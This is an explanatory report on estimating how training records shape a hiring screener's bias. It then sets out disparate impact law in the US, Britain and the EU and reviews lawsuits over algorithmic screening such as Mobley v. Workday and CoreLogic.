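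A developer can run the experiment on a small model and assume that the data would affect a large one similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this assumption by training language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. Datasets that gave a model with 57 million parameters a low loss generally did the same for one with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train. This was true even on some tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. The relationship became weak on two of the six test sets when the small model was trained with 1/370 of the large one's computation.

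Training settings can matter as much as size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), small models' rankings of datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with large models' rankings when the small models were trained with standard step sizes, and above 0.92 when they were trained with smaller steps. Both studies measured general performance, and neither tested whether data's effect on a gap between groups carries over from small models to large ones. Even if the rankings correlate, a 5-point effect in a small model may not be a 5-point effect in a large one.

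**Several experiments in one run.** Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, carried out ten experiments in a single training run of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing 1.8% of the training data in total. The run reproduced the findings of five earlier studies. The approach assumes that the experiments don't affect one another, which the researchers checked beforehand by training existing checkpoints a little further. This assumption is plausible when one experiment concerns memorised text and another arithmetic. The approach would fail for ten offices whose records all affect the same selection-rate gap, because one run would give only their combined effect.

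Someone who has the data and the finished screener, but not the training procedure, can estimate the effect of the old office's records by training the screener further with and without them. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, recommend subtracting the effect of further training itself and averaging over several random data orders. Suppose the gap is 12.0 points at first, 11.5 after further training on all the records, and 10.5 after further training without the old office's. The estimated effect of those records is 1.0 point, because further training itself accounts for 0.5 of the 1.5-point drop.

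Wei and colleagues say that this measures how sensitive the finished model is to the data, not how much the data contributed to it. A screener's behaviour may persist long after the records that caused it are gone, so a small effect doesn't show that the records were harmless. Repeating the extra training many times from one screener also doesn't show how other screeners would respond. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) makes the same point about methods that try to erase data from a finished model. It made ten erasure attempts on each of 75 separately trained models and found that results could depend on the starting model.

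MAGIC, a single-model attribution method, can predict how removing the old office's records would change the screener in use, without retraining on the reduced data. Ilyas and Engstrom report that one measurement on a small image classifier took MAGIC 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. MAGIC normally needs smooth training and an exact record of the run. Its weakest assumption here would be that a straight-line estimate still works when a fifth of the records are removed together. If the employer can do even one more training run, it should retrain without the top-ranked group, using the original seed, and compare the actual change with the prediction.

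## What must be proved in a disparate impact case?

A woman rejected by the screener could bring a disparate impact claim in the United States without retraining the model. She would have to prove that the screener caused the disparity, but not which records or training choices made it behave as it does. The employer would then have to justify using it. If the employer succeeded, she could still win by proving that it had refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

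The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates these three steps with an employer that hires only people at least six feet tall for its stockroom. Applicants show that the rule excludes far more women than men, and nobody has to explain why women are shorter. The employer replies that workers must be able to reach the top shelves. The applicants then suggest using step stools instead.

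### How the courts and Congress built the test

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on standardised tests for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The company lost because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

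In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a Black bank teller applied for four promotions, and each time supervisors with no precise criteria chose a white candidate. The Court held that disparate impact law covers personal judgement as well as tests and fixed rules. Four justices added that a claimant must identify the specific practice responsible for a disparity.

A majority adopted that requirement in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Most of the unskilled workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were not white, while most of the workers in better-paid jobs were. The Court held that this contrast did not establish a prima facie case, the first showing that a claimant must make. It also eased the employer's burden by requiring the employer only to produce some evidence of a business justification, which the claimant then had to persuade the court to reject.

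In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the rule on justification in Title VII cases but kept the requirement to identify a particular practice, with one exception. The resulting text, 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k), divides the burden of proof as follows.

| Step | What must be proved | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie case | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact | Claimant |
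| Business necessity | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Another practice would serve the employer's needs with a smaller disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it | Claimant |

The standard of proof is the preponderance of the evidence, which British lawyers call the balance of probabilities. A fact is proved if it is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses.

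This is a lower standard than the 95% confidence that scientists often use, but the two measure different things. A p-value of 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a disparity at least this large one time in 20, not that the claimant is 95% likely to be right. A judge also weighs evidence that the p-value leaves out, such as how the employer used the screener and whether the data are complete.

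### Identifying the practice

Suppose human interviewers hire half of the men and half of the women whom the screener selected, so the employer hires 150 men and 90 women. The interviewers treated the two groups equally, so the claimant should challenge the screener.

The claimant could do so even if the interviewers had made up for the disparity by hiring more women. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a written test at 68% of the white candidates' rate, but the state later promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. The Supreme Court held that the later promotions were no defence to a claim by the candidates the test had excluded.

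Under the exception in the 1991 Act, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant proves that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". For example, if the employer had recorded only the final hires, the claimant might be unable to separate the screener's effect from the interviewers'. A congressional memorandum on the Act gives the example of an employer that uses minimum height and weight together to measure strength.

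Similar reasoning could apply to the parts of the screener, which might combine hundreds of items from each application, with the effect of one item depending on the others. A claimant could argue that the screener is a single practice, much as the Court in *Griggs* considered whole tests without asking which questions had caused the disparity. An employer might answer that its expert can separate the parts by rescoring the applicants without particular items. The claimant would then have to persuade the court that rescoring does not separate the parts, or that the whole screener is one practice even if it does.

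If the employer proves that a specific practice does not cause the disparity, the Act does not require the employer to justify that practice.

### Is the disparity large enough?

The screener's selection ratio is 0.60, below the four-fifths guideline of 0.80. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the difference. The usual calculation for the hiring example has three steps.

1. The screener selected 480 of the 2,000 applicants, or 24%.
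2. If sex made no difference, the gap between the two groups' rates would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0191, or 1.91 percentage points.
3. The actual gap is 12 points, and 12 / 1.91 is about 6.3 standard deviations.

Chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about one time in three billion. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court noted that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make social scientists doubt that it arose by chance. Courts have since used this as a rough threshold in employment cases.

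The ratio and the number of standard deviations can point in different directions, because only the second depends on the number of applicants.

| Men selected | Women selected | Selection ratio | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 6.3 |
| 30 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| 30,000 of 100,000 | 29,000 of 100,000 | 0.97 | 4.9 |

The disparity in the last row is almost certainly not due to chance, but a court could still consider it too small to matter. Lawyers call this a lack of practical significance.

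The calculation also treats the screener as fixed, because the claimant dealt with only one. Variation between training runs therefore matters much less than it would in an experiment on what caused the screener's behaviour.

Even when chance has been ruled out, a disparity may have another explanation. In *Wards Cove*, the Court objected that the cannery workers were the wrong comparison group because many were not qualified for the better-paid jobs. An employer could argue that the women who applied were less likely than the men to have a licence that the law requires for the job. But adjusting for every difference between applicants could hide the effect in dispute. If the screener marks people down for career breaks, comparing only men and women with the same career breaks would remove much of the disparity that the screener produces.

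### Robust causality

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas housing group had complained that Texas awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court also held that a statistical disparity is not enough by itself, and that the claimant must point to a policy that caused it. The Court called this requirement "robust causality" and said it protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create".

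The Court warned that the housing group might find this difficult, because many factors affect where developers build. The trial court later found that the group had not tied the disparity to a specific policy, and ruled against it.

The causal link was much simpler in another housing case. An Arizona water district with about 300 customers charged new tenants of one public housing complex a refundable deposit of $180, while other new customers paid $55. Black households made up 38.9% of the complex but 2.9% of the district's customers. Households headed by women with children made up 89% of the complex and 34.3% of the customers.

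The trial court ruled that the tenants had not shown robust causality because everyone in the complex paid the same deposit. This is like looking only at the applicants the screener rejected and finding that it treated them all alike. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Southwest Fair Housing Council, Inc. v. Maricopa Domestic Water Improvement District* (Bea, 2021) that the right comparison was between customers who paid the higher deposit and those who did not. The disparity in deposits would not have existed without the policy, so the tenants had proved causation.

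Bea describes robust causality as proof, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the policy "created or exacerbated" the disparity. Other possible causes of the disparity include social conditions, government mandates and policies of the defendant that the claimant has not challenged. The tenants did not have to show how the water district came to adopt its policy, or why so many Black families and single mothers lived in public housing.

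The hiring example has a similar chain of causes:

old office's records → screener → selection-rate gap

The claimant has to prove that the screener caused the gap between groups. Training data attribution estimates how the training records affected the screener's behaviour, and the claimant's prima facie case would not fail if those records had made no difference to that behaviour.

Courts usually infer from the pass rates that a selection test caused a disparity, without working out what the employer would have done without the test. The claimant would therefore not normally have to show that human recruiters would have selected more women. If the recruiters were worse, the employer might use that to argue that it had improved matters, but the screener would still have passed 30% of men and 18% of women.

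### What if the inequality was there already?

Courts disagree about causation when a policy affects one group more because of an existing inequality. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a landlord in Virginia required every adult tenant to prove that they were in the country legally. Latinos in the state were about ten times as likely as other people to be undocumented. The trial court reasoned that the landlord did not cause that difference. The Fourth Circuit disagreed and held that the tenants had shown robust causality, because the policy itself put Latino families at greater risk of eviction.

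The Fifth Circuit took a narrower view in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property Co.* (2019). Landlords around Dallas refused tenants with government housing vouchers, and most households with vouchers were Black. The majority held that the housing group had not adequately alleged causation, partly because the landlords were not responsible for where Black and white people already lived. One judge dissented on this point. Bea notes that the Fifth Circuit's decision describes four views of robust causality among the appeals courts, but Bea did not choose between them because the water deposit was such a clear case.

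The difference could decide a case about the screener. Suppose the screener gives points for unbroken employment, and women in the applicant pool have had more career breaks than men. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, the employer caused the disparity by turning career breaks into rejections. An employer relying on the Fifth Circuit's approach would argue that it did not cause women to take more breaks.

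The Fourth Circuit's approach fits *Griggs* better. Duke Power had not caused the difference in high school graduation rates, but its diploma requirement turned that difference into exclusion from jobs. The narrower approach has some support in the Supreme Court's warning about disparities that defendants did not create. Taken to its limit, however, it would also defeat the six-foot stockroom claim, because the employer did not cause the average height difference between men and women.

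Neither approach requires an explanation of how a model learned its behaviour. They differ on whether an inequality outside the employer's control breaks the link between the policy and the disparity.

### Justifying the practice

The water district won at the later steps. A bill of $184.45 had once gone unpaid, and the county that owned the complex refused to pay its tenants' debts. Bea held that a $180 deposit served the district's legitimate interest in being paid. Under this housing test, a policy must serve a legitimate interest "in a significant way", but it need not be essential.

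The tenants suggested suing the county, pursuing former tenants for the money, or charging everyone the higher deposit. They offered no evidence that any of these would work equally well at no greater cost or burden, so establishing causation was not enough to win the case.

Under Title VII, the employer has to prove that the screener is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The most obvious evidence would be a validation study, such as one showing that people with higher scores later do the job better. Showing that the screener accurately predicts past recruiters' decisions would not be enough, since those recruiters may have judged applicants badly.

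To prove a less discriminatory alternative, the claimant might offer a second screener with a smaller gap between groups. She would have to show that it selects equally good workers and that the employer refuses to use it. She would not have to explain why the two screeners differ.

A claimant who proves disparate impact under Title VII can seek back pay or an order to stop the practice that caused it, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination.

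### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

The statute and the Supreme Court's precedents still allow disparate impact claims in late 2026, but federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing them. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the Congressional Research Service notes that private litigants can still bring claims.

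On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) would keep the three steps but make each one harder for claimants.

- Claimants would have to allege facts showing that the specific practice caused the disparity when they file the case, and prove it later.
- Employers would only have to show that the practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would be presumed job-related.
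- Claimants would have to prove that an alternative was equally effective. If its cost or effectiveness was reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it, and not courts or private claimants. Even under the opinion's stricter rules, a claimant must prove that the employer's practice caused the disparity.

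The EEOC has since withdrawn some of its own guidance. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports that the agency voted in October to rescind its advice about applicants with criminal records. The agency also plans to rescind its 1978 guidelines, which would remove the four-fifths guideline and the official method for validating a test. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says employers would still have to prove business necessity, but with less guidance on how to do so. Courts might continue to use the same validation principles, which draw on decades of research and case law.

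Changes to regulations matter more where the underlying statute is less explicit.

**Lending.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test, the lending version of disparate impact, from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Borrowers can still argue that the Act itself covers disparate impact, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it does.

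**Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed in January to delete its 2013 disparate impact rule. HUD appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that deletion would leave courts to define the test. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision would still allow claims under the Fair Housing Act.

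**Federally funded programmes.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but private claimants cannot use it to sue over disparate impact. They have depended on federal agencies to enforce their own disparate impact rules, so rescinding those rules has a much larger effect than it would under Title VII. The Justice Department rescinded its rule in December 2025, and the Education Department did the same in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the health department's change.

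Many states have kept or strengthened the theory. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules, and New York wrote the theory into its employment discrimination statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections. A national employer could therefore face a state investigation over a screener that the EEOC would ignore.

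### The constitutional dispute

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that disparate impact law encourages employers to discriminate. Employers who fear a lawsuit over unequal results may adjust their decisions to make the results more equal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe it would lose a disparate impact case. Justice Scalia agreed, but warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional.

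The Office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office argues that courts should read Title VII similarly. A disparity would then be evidence of likely intent, but it would not be enough for liability if the employer had a plausible business reason.

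Defenders of disparate impact can point out that Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991 without mentioning intent in the test. Title VII already has separate provisions against intentional discrimination. In *Griggs*, the Court ruled for the workers even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The 1991 Act's stated purpose was to codify the meaning of business necessity in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. That purpose is difficult to reconcile with a defence that requires an employer to show only that its practice is rational or helpful.

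Supporters can also answer the objection about quotas. An employer can often comply by removing an unnecessary requirement for everyone, without treating any applicant differently because of race or sex. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court similarly said that courts ordering remedies should concentrate on eliminating the offending practice by race-neutral means. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters also value the theory as a way to uncover hidden motives and remove the effects of past discrimination.

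The defenders have the better argument from the text of Title VII, but the objection about incentives is serious, because an employer can make a small change to a screener solely to improve one group's numbers. *Callais* also makes it harder to assume that the present Supreme Court will keep the older reading. The objection is somewhat weaker for the women in the hiring example, since courts review government distinctions by sex less strictly than those by race. But the Office of Legal Counsel applies its limits to every kind of claim under Title VII.

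If courts adopted the Office's view, the employer's reasons for choosing the screener would become more important. Evidence that managers knew about the old office's refusals and used its records anyway might then help show intent. That evidence would concern what the managers knew, not the mathematical effect of those records on the model.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under section 19 of the Equality Act 2010, a claimant must show that a "provision, criterion or practice" puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and puts the claimant at that disadvantage too. The employer can defend the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

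The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that the claimant need not explain why the disadvantage arises. Civil servants had to pass a general skills test to be promoted. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. The probability of each result arising by chance was 0.1%. Nobody knew why the test had these effects.

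The Court of Appeal had required the claimants to prove the reason for the disadvantage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because nothing in the Act requires an explanation. Lady Hale gave the example of chess, in which women have lower average grades than men for reasons that are not agreed. Requiring a high chess grade for a job would put women at a disadvantage whatever the reason for the gap. The law requires a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, and statistical evidence can establish it.

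A claimant still has to show that the practice disadvantaged them personally. In *Essop*, failing the test was initially enough to show this, but the employer could respond that a particular candidate had failed for another reason, such as not preparing or not finishing. A woman challenging the screener would have to show that it rejected her, and the employer could try to prove that she had no chance of selection because she lacked a required licence.

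In the same judgment, the UK Supreme Court decided a second case, *Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice*, which also involved inequalities that existed before the practice. The Prison Service paid chaplains more the longer they had worked there. Muslim chaplains had worked there for less time on average because the Prison Service had employed only Christian chaplains on salaries until 2002. The Court held that the pay scale put Muslim chaplains at a disadvantage, and that the reason for the disadvantage did not have to be unlawful or within the employer's control. This holding is close to the Fourth Circuit's approach. But the claimant lost because the employer had justified the pay scale.

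European Union law defines indirect discrimination in much the same way, but the burden of proof can shift earlier than it does in the United States. Under the EU's equality directives, once claimants establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was no breach. Section 136 of Britain's Equality Act contains a similar rule. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021) that claimants must first prove the underlying facts on the balance of probabilities.

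The European Court of Justice has used the shifting burden to help claimants who cannot see how a decision was made. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid supplements to individual workers without explaining how it calculated them. Men's average pay was 6.85% higher than women's. The Court held that an employer with a completely opaque pay system must prove that the system does not discriminate if women show that they earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of workers.

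Claimants still have limited access to information. In *Meister* (2012), a company twice refused to interview a woman, who asked who had got the job and why. The Court held that EU law did not entitle her to that information, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to provide any of it when deciding whether to presume discrimination. In an EU case about the screener, if the employer could not explain its model, this would therefore be more likely to harm the employer than the claimant.

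## What have courts asked for when the decision-maker was an algorithm?

American courts have mostly asked whether the software, or the company that sold it, caused the claimant's rejection. None of the rulings below required a claimant to trace a disparity to training data. Training data has mattered in only one of the cases, *Mobley v. Workday*, and only as an allegation.

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and considers whether they make the claim plausible. The court decides later, usually at trial, what happened. Most of the rulings on algorithms come from the dismissal stage.

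| Case and date | Stage | Findings of fact? | Role of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley*, July 2024 | Motion to dismiss | No | Alleged bias in the data helped make causation plausible |
| *Mobley*, May 2025 | Preliminary certification of the age claim | No | Workday argued that effects would vary with each employer's staff |
| *Mobley*, June 2026 | Motion to dismiss new claims | No | None reported |
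| *CoreLogic*, February 2026 | Appeal after a trial | Yes | None |
| *SafeRent*, 2024 | Settlement | No | None reported |

### Workday and the 100 rejections

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

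Workday argued that employment discrimination law did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes also cover an employer's agents, and Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting candidates. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

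On causation, Lin relied on several allegations together.

- Mobley had failed at the screening stage for a wide range of jobs, although he was qualified for them.
- Some rejections came outside business hours, which suggested that no person had made them.
- Workday's systems relied on biased training data.
- Researchers had documented bias in similar systems, and Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm that disadvantaged women.

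The allegation about training data therefore helped the claim survive, but Mobley didn't have to identify the data or estimate its effect. He had little other evidence, and his complaint didn't even say who had got the jobs instead of him, so a reason to expect bias helped make up for the missing statistics. A claimant who has selection rates for each group needs such an allegation much less.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, that knowledge alone would not show that it intended them.

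### What the "unified policy" ruling decided

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) required only "substantial allegations" that these applicants were in a similar position. Lin held that Mobley had "substantially alleged the existence of a unified policy", the use of Workday's AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. She did not find that the system in fact worked the same way for everyone.

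Workday objected that employers could switch its AI features on or off. It also used Mobley's allegation about training data to argue that the effects of one tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, would depend on who already worked for each employer. Mobley had alleged that the tool learned only from a company's current employees. If it did, a company with a young workforce might get very different results from one with an older workforce. When a tool learns more from each employer, it becomes easier to believe that it copies prejudice but harder to treat it as one policy.

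Lin replied that statistics can prove the net effect of a single policy even if it affects some parts of an organisation more than others. Evidence common to the whole group could also settle whether any disparity came from employers' preferences or from Workday's own algorithms. She left Workday free to show later that its system does not operate in a unified way.

Applicants could join if Workday's AI had assessed them but not recommended them, and either the employer had received the result or the software had rejected them automatically. They did not need to have been qualified for the jobs.

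### Mobley in 2026

On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the newly added claims go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California law could protect applicants in other states because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the claimants had not followed the right procedure to add it. This was another ruling on allegations, which Workday denies. The company says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

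Workday can now challenge the "unified policy" with evidence. On November 10 it asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The claimants challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined.

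These are one side's arguments, and Lin has yet to rule on them. The hearing on the age group is set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). For its point about training data, Workday needs to prove only that the data differed, not estimate how the data affected the models.

### CoreLogic and the landlord's settings

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* went to trial, so the courts had to decide what the software had done. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him with a brain injury. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records. CrimSAFE reported "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential turned him down. The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which Arroyo later got dismissed. She argued that refusing tenants because of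 criminal records had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

CoreLogic won on this claim at trial, and the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for it again in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). The trial judge had thought that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic. The appeal judges held that a company can break the Act without being a landlord, but that Arroyo had to prove that CoreLogic was the proximate cause of the refusal. This requires a "direct relation" between the company's conduct and the harm, not just that the harm was foreseeable. The judges noted that other appeals courts give more weight to the phrase "robust causality", but based their decision on the directness requirement.

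The trial evidence showed that WinnResidential controlled most of the process. It chose which kinds of offence counted and how far back to search, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It also decided who could see the full report, whether to investigate further and whether to accept the applicant. In its default message, CoreLogic told landlords to verify the records and follow their own policies. The court concluded that the refusal resulted from decisions WinnResidential made after CoreLogic had supplied the tool.

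Some evidence suggests that CrimSAFE had more influence than this. WinnResidential had hidden the full report from its on-site staff, so the leasing agent who told Arroyo about the refusal had not seen the charge. WinnResidential had also told a state commission that it trusted CoreLogic's reports and did not know the facts behind them. But the court treated the hidden report as WinnResidential's own choice, because CrimSAFE gave every user full access by default.

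The court did not decide whether WinnResidential's criteria had an unlawful disparate impact, because they were not CoreLogic's criteria. CrimSAFE filtered criminal records by rules that the landlord set, so there was no behaviour learned from training data to trace.

Workday will probably want to show at trial that its customers have similar control. However, *CoreLogic* does not bind a court in California, and the employment statutes define an employer to include its agents, while the housing statute applied in *CoreLogic* has no such definition for landlords. Lin has also allowed claims from people whose scores were only sent to an employer, who then decided. That may be a looser connection than the Second Circuit would accept.

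If a vendor built the hiring screener and the employer chose the cut-off, even a perfect estimate of how the old office's records affected the screener would not settle whether the vendor or the employer caused the rejections. The employer might try to blame the software, but Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

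### SafeRent and the review of 15 actions

*Louis v. SafeRent* ended in a settlement, so the court made no finding on what caused the alleged disparity. SafeRent sold landlords a score for rental applicants. A group of applicants in Massachusetts sued in 2022, alleging that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants, especially those who paid with housing vouchers. They objected to the score's use of credit history, which tends to be worse for these groups. They also argued that it was inaccurate for people with vouchers, because a voucher guarantees the landlord's rent. SafeRent agreed in 2024 to pay $2.28 million and to change how it screens people with vouchers.

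The case is one of 15 in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025), which reviews lawsuits, complaints to regulators and official investigations in the United States up to May 2025. The review is not exhaustive, because many state and agency records are hard to search. Seven of the 15 cases had ended in settlements, according to the full list, although the text describes one of these, a mortgage case, as still in progress. Five were pending, including *CoreLogic*, and three had ended without a settlement.

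In Chien and colleagues' descriptions, none of the 15 cases depended on tracing bias to training data, though *Mobley* comes closest. The complainants usually blamed something easier to observe.

| Alleged problem | Example |
|---|---|
| An age limit | iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60 |
| Information the algorithm used | Allstate's credit scoring led to higher insurance premiums for minority customers |
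| Information it left out | A parole risk score ignored prisoners' maturity and rehabilitation |
| Errors | Rite Aid's facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as shoplifters, especially women and people from ethnic minorities |
| Choice of audience | Meta's system delivered housing advertisements unequally by race and sex |

An investigator could study most of these problems by reading the rules, changing an input or counting errors. When New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card, for example, it used regression analysis to look for disparities. The bank could also identify the factors, such as income and missed payments, behind each decision customers had complained about. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

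Chien and colleagues identify five areas where investigators need better research.

- **Less discriminatory algorithms.** Many models can be about equally accurate but produce different disparities. Investigators lack efficient ways to search for the ones with smaller disparities.
- **Cascading bias.** A biased credit score can affect later scores for jobs, insurance and housing, and researchers have few ways to measure the combined effect.
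- **Measuring impact.** Investigators need methods that can cope with complex systems whose behaviour changes over time, and that can estimate long-term losses such as reduced family wealth.
- **Information barriers.** Companies may have incomplete records or withhold them. Investigators may have to reconstruct an old model from fragments of code and logs, or work out what was in the training data from a partial sample.
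- **Missing group information.** Allstate did not record its customers' race, so the parties could not notify the people its pricing might have affected. Investigators can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but this adds uncertainty.

The work on information barriers is the most relevant to training data attribution, because estimating the effect of data requires knowing what the data was. On cascading bias, Chien and colleagues write that investigators must trace discrimination through the whole chain of systems. The law usually requires less of a claimant who challenges only the last score, though a court that followed the Fifth Circuit's narrower view of causation might require as much.

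### Does disparate impact law suit algorithms?

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in a 2016 article that employers could justify biased algorithms too easily. Courts may accept a selection method as job-related if it predicts performance at work, and machine learning is designed to find predictive patterns. A model could therefore count as job-related even if its patterns reflected past prejudice. Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that showing a hiring model correlates with job performance adds little if the model was built from such correlations. She called the doctrine "a poor fit" for algorithmic hiring.

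In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) reject what they call a near-consensus that existing law cannot keep up with algorithms. They give three reasons for thinking that algorithms are easier to challenge than people.

- An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so differences in its results are clear statistical evidence.
- An expert can run it again with different inputs, or compare it with an alternative. This also makes it easy to identify as a particular practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that decisions left to thousands of individual managers did not amount to a common practice.
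- It is a single process, whereas a manager's decision may mix explicit criteria with mood, prejudice and office culture.

Kim and Eisler argue that the real obstacle is that claimants "cannot challenge what they cannot see". Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own results. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers submit invented applications, requiring companies to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to audit algorithms.

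They are right that a claimant can make a first showing against a model that nobody understands. Their account of the employer's defence is less convincing. They expect a company to struggle to justify a model its own engineers can't explain, but a validation study might be enough even if nobody could explain the scores, which is the weakness that Barocas and Selbst identified.

*CoreLogic* is also hard to explain by a lack of information. The Second Circuit dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's claim because the organisation had no right to sue, and Arroyo lost, after a full trial, because the vendor had not caused the refusal. Better data on outcomes would not have changed either result, yet Kim and Eisler treat limits on who can sue and uncertainty about vendors' liability as secondary problems.

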